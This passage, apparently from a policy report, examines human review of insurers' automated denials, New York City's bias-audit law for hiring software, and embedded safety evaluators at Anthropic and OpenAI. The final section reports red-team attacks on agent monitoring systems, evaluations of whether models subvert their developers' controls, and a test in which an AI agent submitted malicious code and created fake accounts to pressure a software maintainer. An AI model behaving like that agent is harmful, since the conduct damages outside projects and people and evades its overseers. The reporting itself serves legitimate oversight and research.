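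A random sample of denials can measure insurers' errors much better than appeals can, because it includes the patients who gave up. The inspector general took such a sample from denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019. The American Hospital Association (2022) reported that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. Potter cites a reversal rate of more than 80% for appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2023. The figures are from different years, but they show how an insurer could lose most appeals even if most of its denials were correct. The reversal rate may also vary with the type of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed only 36% of the appealed denials for long-term hospitals.

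The nursing-facility figures are still alarming. Two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted in a July letter to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive that the company had reversed 99.7% of the appealed denials. A careful doctor's denials should sometimes hold up on appeal. If nearly all are reversed, either the first review is poor or the insurer doesn't think its denials are worth defending.

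UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these denials, and that medical directors never relied on it to deny such requests. If that is true, people working without the tool made these denials, which were reversed as soon as anyone objected.

The evidence from the years when the tool was in wider use is only suggestive. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. The company was automating several parts of the process at the time, and insurers had relaxed some reviews early in the pandemic, so 2020 is a low starting point.

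### Why reviewers defer to software

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee software used by governments. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, which is to spot and correct the software's mistakes. He also argued that having a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer when it fails. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the software at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

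Green's second complaint was about governments, but it fits PxDx well. The doctor's signature made an automatic rejection look like a medical judgement, and van Terheyden had to guess from his letter's vague wording that nobody had looked at his case.

The insurance cases show several reasons for deferring to automated recommendations, and they need different remedies. Cigna's doctors had no time, and the company sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. They also lacked information. Two former Cigna doctors said claims routed for denial omitted even the patient's race and gender. At naviHealth, the alleged 1% target would have made disagreement risky for staff. The Senate subcommittee had earlier found ways insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations, although every insurer it investigated insisted that people made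 the final denials.

Automation bias is a further, psychological problem that can remain even when the reviewer has time and a full file. It can lead the reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors received advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. The sample is small, and errors in half the cases are unrealistically frequent,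 but that frequency should if anything have made the doctors more cautious.

The experiments on AI agents suggested that reviewers can still help when they have few decisions to make and mistakes are common. A wider review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), points to another condition. It pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when they were not. By that standard, a doctor should be a useful check on PxDx, because the patient's file contains far more than the two codes PxDx uses. But Cigna's process didn't have the doctor open the file, so the doctor lacked that extra information.

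Human review without software is also fallible. HHS OIG (2022) examined wrongful denials from 2019 and found that the causes included reviewers' mistakes and requests for documents the insurer did not need, because the records already on file were sufficient. A good matching program might have prevented some of these errors. The case for a human reviewer depends on how many errors the reviewer removes and how many the reviewer adds, and insurers have published very little about either.

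### What the law asks for

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, is the most direct rule. Under it, only a licensed doctor, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's software may not base its determination solely on data about groups. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds would clearly break the Act, but it does not set a minimum time per case or require insurers to publish review times.

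The California law would also have done little for Lokken, even if he had lived in the state, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage. The federal rules also require a doctor or other suitable professional to review any denial made on medical grounds. UnitedHealth says it meets that requirement, and what remains of the lawsuit concerns only what the company promised in its insurance documents.

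The EU AI Act goes further than either on automation bias, because it requires that overseers be able to guard against it. It also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, but even then they may not cover a tool like PxDx. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance, and software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and services. A private insurer's program for rejecting bills doesn't clearly fit either category.

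### How to tell whether a review is real

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure, and it is enough to expose the worst practices. An insurer's computers can record whether the doctor opened the file and for how long. The figures should show the full distribution of times, since an average of four minutes could hide thousands of cases that took two seconds. A regulator should not rely on time alone, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

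The second measure is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that the reviewer rejects. A rate near zero suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. naviHealth's alleged target would have limited overrides by capping how many patients staff could let stay past the projected date.

A higher override rate is better only if the overrides are correct. Suppose, as a made-up example, that software recommends 1,000 denials and 100 of them are wrong. Three doctors review the same cases:

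| | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reads the files | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 140 |

The second and third doctors have the same override rate of 5%, but the second removes almost a third of the errors, while the third does more harm than a doctor who reads nothing. The second doctor still misses 60 of the 100 wrong denials, so the share of errors caught matters as much as the accuracy of the overrides.

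Filling in such a table with real figures requires knowing which decisions were right. Independent doctors could re-decide a random sample of cases from the full file, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first doctor's decision. The sample would have to include denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general's study of 2019 denials shows that such sampling is feasible, although it evaluated the insurers' final decisions and did not separate the software's contribution from the doctor's.

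In July, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare, among other things, how many of its reviewers are doctors, how many denials patients appealed and how many appeals succeeded. They also asked about any new policies to stop predictive tools from "unduly influencing" clinicians. They did not specifically ask how long a review takes or how often a doctor overrules the software, though those figures would be the quickest way to check whether such policies work.

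## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the main results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial software. Few employers have published audit results, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

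### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess people who apply for a job or promotion. According to the city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the vendor that made it. The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, and to remote jobs attached to one. It covers software that screens out applicants at an early stage, but not software that only searches for potential applicants.

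An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it need not compare them by age or disability. The employer must then publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them, though a general notice on its website is enough.

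Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 every day. But it notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is a system, a job posting or an applicant. If each applicant counts as a violation, a large employer could owe far more.

Local Law 144 does not penalize employers for a bad audit result. If an audit shows that the software selects white applicants at twice the rate of Black applicants, the employer can publish the result and keep using the software. It may still be breaking other laws against discrimination, as the city reminds employers in its guidance. Illinois directly prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, under amendments to its Human Rights Act in force since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

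### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the software passes 40 of the women and 60 of the men to the next stage. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, and the men's is 1. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio.

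The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If the software passed 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men, the ratio would still be 0.67, but one more woman would raise it to 0.83. With 200 people in each group, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts good work. A program that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group but would be useless to the employer. A tool with a ratio of 0.67 might be measuring a skill the job needs, or it might be marking women down for career breaks that don't affect how well they work. To find out, someone would have to compare the tool's scores with how well people later did the job, and the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected.

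When a tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the audit counts the share of each group that scored above the median, but the employer may use a different cutoff. If half of 200 women and half of 200 men score above the median, the ratio is 1, meaning the rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, that might be 30 men and 10 women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, criticise the law's metrics for not reflecting how employers use the tools.

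### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent employers such as shops and warehouses.

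These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which outsiders find no evidence of compliance but can't tell whether the law applied in the first place. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and some of these are perfectly legal:

| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
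|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It had an audit but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It notified applicants by post or email | No, but it must still publish the audit |
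| It put the documents where few people would find them | Probably, because the summary must be easy to find |

The second reason is the most troublesome, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Read literally, the rules exempt an employer that gives the software's score 50% of the weight and a recruiter's rating the other 50%, but require an audit if the software's share rises to 51%.

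Two companies can therefore use the same program on the same applicants, and only one has to have it audited. A tool can also fall outside the law if a recruiter looks at the applications, although the insurance cases show that a person's sign-off may mean little. If the recruiter always follows the software's ranking, the tool is probably still covered, but an applicant can't know whether the recruiter does.

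Wright and colleagues also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Some people anticipated this when the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) consulted the public on two drafts of its rules. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 of the comments from January 2023 and found that civil society groups often wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Companies that make or use hiring software wanted to keep the test, and it stayed.

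### What the published audits contain

The audits that Wright and colleagues found look reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts would make it 98%.) Either the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with bad results don't publish them.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer had published a report with low ratios for two groups but took it down before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

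An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish its audit, since anyone suing it for discrimination could use the audit as evidence. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. Their main example, the first federal settlement over hiring software, doesn't support this very well, because the settlement was for $365,000, less than the maximum fine for a year. But an employer that doesn't expect the city to fine it may reasonably fear a lawsuit more.

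Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and collected a larger set of 116 audits, published in 44 reports. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, compared with nine of the 386 ratios in the earlier study. Both results can be right because the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about half of all reports of that length will contain at least one. The tools therefore look much fairer when low results are counted by ratio than by audit.

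Missing data could make a group's true ratio higher or lower than the reported one. In 83% of the audits, the employer or vendor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software passes 54 of 200 Asian applicants and 60 of 200 white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Asian and the software rejected them, the true ratio would be 54/250 divided by 30%, or 0.72. If it passed all 50, Asian applicants would have the higher rate (104/250, or 41.6%), and the ratio for white applicants would be 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share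 fell to 28%.

Some audits contain little information about real hiring. The rules allow an employer with too little data of its own to use pooled data from several employers or "test data", which doesn't come from real use of the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit done this way will almost certainly find little bias, whatever the tool does. When reports used pooled data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report.

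Auditors apparently disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison when calculating impact ratios. The rules require them to divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should be higher than 1, yet 54% of the audits included at least one that was. Gerchick and colleagues also couldn't find the date of the tool's first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, but the team has published its data so that others can check these counts.

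### Auditors chosen and paid by the audited

The employer, or sometimes the vendor, chooses and pays the auditor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Its guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor, helped to develop, sell or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest, because otherwise no paid auditor would qualify.

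Auditors have a reason to be lenient, because a client who dislikes the result can hire another auditor next year. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom worked on these audits, between July 2023 and January 2024. Two thought the money might threaten auditors' independence. Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some also sold advice on data management or AI ethics, which two said was more lucrative than the audits. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but Local Law 144 has no such rule.

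One auditor did not want more distance from clients, because a decent audit was possible only after working closely with them to improve their data. That seems reasonable, but it also means the auditor partly examines the results of their own advice. Interviewees reported that some employers had another department of their own company do early audits, which the city's guidance plainly rules out.

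An auditor can produce a good result without falsifying anything, because the guidance lets the employer limit the data, for example to one region or period, as long as the summary explains the source. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this themselves. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that one auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and they found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their reports.

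The problem also occurs outside AI. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found companies and their outside auditors had reported false data. The city could address this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all covered employers contribute to, so that auditors wouldn't have to please their clients to get more work. Illinois's law for AI developers will forbid audit fees that depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive for a favorable audit, but developers will still choose their own auditors.

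Getting the data was often harder than analysing it. An AI company can give outside evaluators access to its own systems, but most employers rent their hiring software from vendors, which have no duties under the law. Interviewees said that some vendors withheld data to protect their products and that non-disclosure agreements blocked access. One interviewee had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed.

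Some of the auditors' clients didn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity and concluded that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. One client without data on sex assumed that half of its applicants were men and half were women, because that is roughly true of the national population. City rules prohibit guessing people's sex or race, but auditors said it still happened, often based on names.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer therefore complies whether it hires a careful auditor who does much more than the law requires or a cheap one who only calculates the ratios from a spreadsheet the employer prepared.

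### The "first pancake"

One interviewee defended the law as a bad first attempt that later ones could improve on: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better". This defence has some merit. By late 2024, at least 11 organisations had produced audits under the law, and researchers had 116 published results to criticise. The auditing firm Eticas has also built software to automate the audits. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the gaps Eticas staff found in the process, including problems with the metrics and the reliability of the data, to help other governments write better laws.

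Auditors also reported changes inside companies. One said the audits left clients with a single document describing their AI system, and another said employees came to feel entitled to an opinion about how the company used AI. At least one employer told Wright and colleagues that, to comply with the law, it had stopped using hiring software for New York jobs. This fits the interview studies' finding that product teams pay more attention to an ethical problem once a lawyer can connect it to a law.

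But many of the people who describe these benefits sell audits, and none of the evidence shows that applicants face less discrimination. If an employer drops its software, recruiters make the decisions instead, and they may be more biased. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters, so nobody can compare their decisions with the software's. The pancake argument supports the decision to pass the law, but it is a poor reason to leave the law unchanged.

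### One possible breach or seventeen?

The city relies mainly on complaints to find employers that break the law. Its guidance asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, which they are unlikely to know if the employer never disclosed the software. When they published their studies, Wright and colleagues (2024) knew of no complaints, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of no enforcement action.

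In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Auditors made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

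The department had also reviewed 32 of the audits that companies had posted, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Some may not be real breaches, and several could concern the same company, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. Both teams used the same public documents, so lack of access doesn't explain the difference. According to the Comptroller, the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Reviewing posted audits also cannot identify employers that should have posted one and didn't.

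The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells the audits the law requires, so it benefits if employers take that advice.

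The department has since become more aggressive overall. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has been its commissioner since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that the department has a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine planned to regulate AI largely by enforcing existing laws, which would presumably include Local Law 144. But much of the department's recent work concerns prices, hidden fees and subscriptions.

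The interviews and demonstrations are probably the most useful of the department's promises, because staff could ask a recruiter how often the software's top-ranked applicants get an interview and compare the answer with the company's records. The department may need stronger powers to demand those records. WilmerHale says Levine can issue subpoenas, but the firm was describing the department's consumer protection work, and Wright and colleagues say Local Law 144 itself gives the department no power to investigate proactively.

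## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators at the leading AI companies can now see far more than some auditors in New York, who struggled to get even basic data about the software they were examining. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI agents. In November OpenAI made narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies acted voluntarily and negotiated the agreements themselves.

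Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what this misses. Such tests come too late to catch risks from the company's own use of the model, and the danger often depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo's main example is an incident this summer involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose too early in development for tests of a final version to catch it. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but the argument is still good.

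### What makes an evaluator independent

Even an honest evaluator may be able to tell the public little if the company controls the work. It matters who chooses what to examine, who pays, what the evaluator can inspect, who controls publication, and whether the company must act on the findings.

OpenAI's older contracts let it control what outside assessors published. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. But the sample contract it published treated the assessors' own work as OpenAI's confidential information and required them to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. It approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5, but readers could not tell whether it had blocked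 any others.

METR avoids the problem of payment almost entirely. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR gets a lot of free access to the companies' models, for its own research as well as for evaluations, so a company that fell out with it could make METR's other work more expensive by ending that access.

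Personal ties are harder to avoid because the field is small, and most people who know how to evaluate these models have worked or socialised with the people who build them. These ties create a risk that an evaluator will give friends the benefit of the doubt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence standards that apply to accountants.

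### The two arrangements compared

The main terms are as follows:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, with access that Anthropic has promised will be ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a six-week pilot from early December |
| Scope | Broad access. Work so far covers Anthropic's risk reports and the speed of its research | OpenAI agrees a scope with each evaluator and decides whether Transluce gets any extra access it asks for |
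| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None for METR or Transluce. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| What they can inspect | Internal tools and data, a private version of the risk report, and staff | Selected models, training records, test results and monitoring systems, and some staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
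| Acting on findings | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides, but a board committee gets Transluce's unredacted findings |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team also has company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

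OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. Transluce, one of its evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access on 12 September, after Anthropic did. OpenAI now presents the pilots as a way to keep a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly kept that promise but not Altman's stronger one. OpenAI may still keep Altman's, since it has told Transluce that it intends to broaden access in early 2027.

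Apollo's pilot is the closest of the four to an audit, because it will check stated claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far and set its own priorities within it. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems fair. This work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it shouldn't count for much as independent scrutiny.

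Two of the restrictions could matter a lot. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The danger of internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, so the public may learn least about the models for which inside access is most valuable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a training run. If OpenAI won't confirm this and no record of the warning exists, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

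The evaluators have won some protection in return. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the deal. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements with OpenAI about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

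### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

METR has published one assessment based on this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

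METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve quickly has less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

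The estimate relies partly on an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Because that range is so wide, readers need the rest of the evidence to judge whether "about twice" is right.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that its evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had described its power to redact as narrow when it announced the arrangement, but for this report it could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because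 publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between companies worse. But a company protecting its lead would want to remove the same information, and readers can't tell the two motives apart from the redacted report.

METR's earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had stricter formal terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic neither vetoed it nor redacted anything, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal risk report, so they had far less to reveal. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also gives the company more reason to keep that evidence out of the published report.

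Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this is a problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own view, trusting only that the evaluator isn't lying. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators, because other scientists can judge the quality of the work. METR's November report doesn't meet this standard, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

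The report also covers only a small part of what Anthropic promised. Amodei had written that embedded evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. The report studies the pace of research, so it does little of this directly, although the pace affects which of Anthropic's safety thresholds apply.

A shorter review published on the same day came closer to checking a commitment. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and the company called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"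 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This shows what inside access can add. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but it hid how close the estimate was, and only someone who had read both versions could point this out. However, the review came out almost four months after 15 July, a long time for a warning about fast-moving research.

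### Did the findings change anything?

The evaluators have changed documents and tests, but as far as is publicly known they have not stopped or delayed a release.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff about how they used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that appeared after the model's release supported it, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. The Future of Life Institute could not find this kind of outside review of a company's own evidence for any company's leading model. METR's review probably improved the report, but it came when people were already using Opus 4.6.

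OpenAI made a more practical change in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. It had deliberately trained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could do with them, and asked outside assessors to review the method. It changed the method in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Few companies publish their reasons for rejecting outside advice, but the others could easily do the same.

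METR has also staged attacks on the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. One staff member spent three weeks on this at Anthropic in early 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Companies have a strong incentive to fix such weaknesses, so this work may well have had more practical effect than the reviews of risk reports.

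It is too early to judge OpenAI's November agreements. Transluce was due to start in early December, and Apollo's pilot will run into 2027.

### Government institutes and other developers

Government institutes have had access to unreleased models for longer. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and with independent evaluators. It also said that outside assessors received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers.

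The institute can get model versions with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts this among three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. The institute reported the incident itself and said no harm had resulted. Testing without safeguards makes the evaluator responsible for containing the model, and companies can reasonably ask whether every evaluator can do this safely. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost.

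Google and Meta have given outside evaluators deep access at least once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The exercise covered one month and gave companies a "silent exit" option, so others may have started and withdrawn without being named. Many developers offer much less access, and only five of the 13 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index had named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks.

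### A voluntary audit at AstraZeneca

Voluntary audits of AI are older than these arrangements. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), by Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi, describes 12 months in which the drug company AstraZeneca prepared for and went through an audit of its use of AI. The auditors checked whether the company's practices matched its ethics principles, which is much closer to what most AI principles promise than METR's work on loss of control.

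Mökander and Floridi found that the hardest problems had little to do with measuring algorithms. AstraZeneca's business units worked fairly independently, so it was hard to get them all to follow the same standard. The company also had to decide which systems the audit should cover, explain it to staff and persuade them to change how they worked. It was also hard to measure whether the audit had improved any outcomes.

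Anthropic and OpenAI have fewer products than AstraZeneca, and most of the risk comes from a handful of models, so it is clearer where to start. But their evaluators have more trouble with secrecy and unsettled science. They also share AstraZeneca's last problem: METR can show that a survey was badly designed or that a threshold may have been crossed, but nobody has shown that its involvement made the models safer.

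### Goodwill or a legal right

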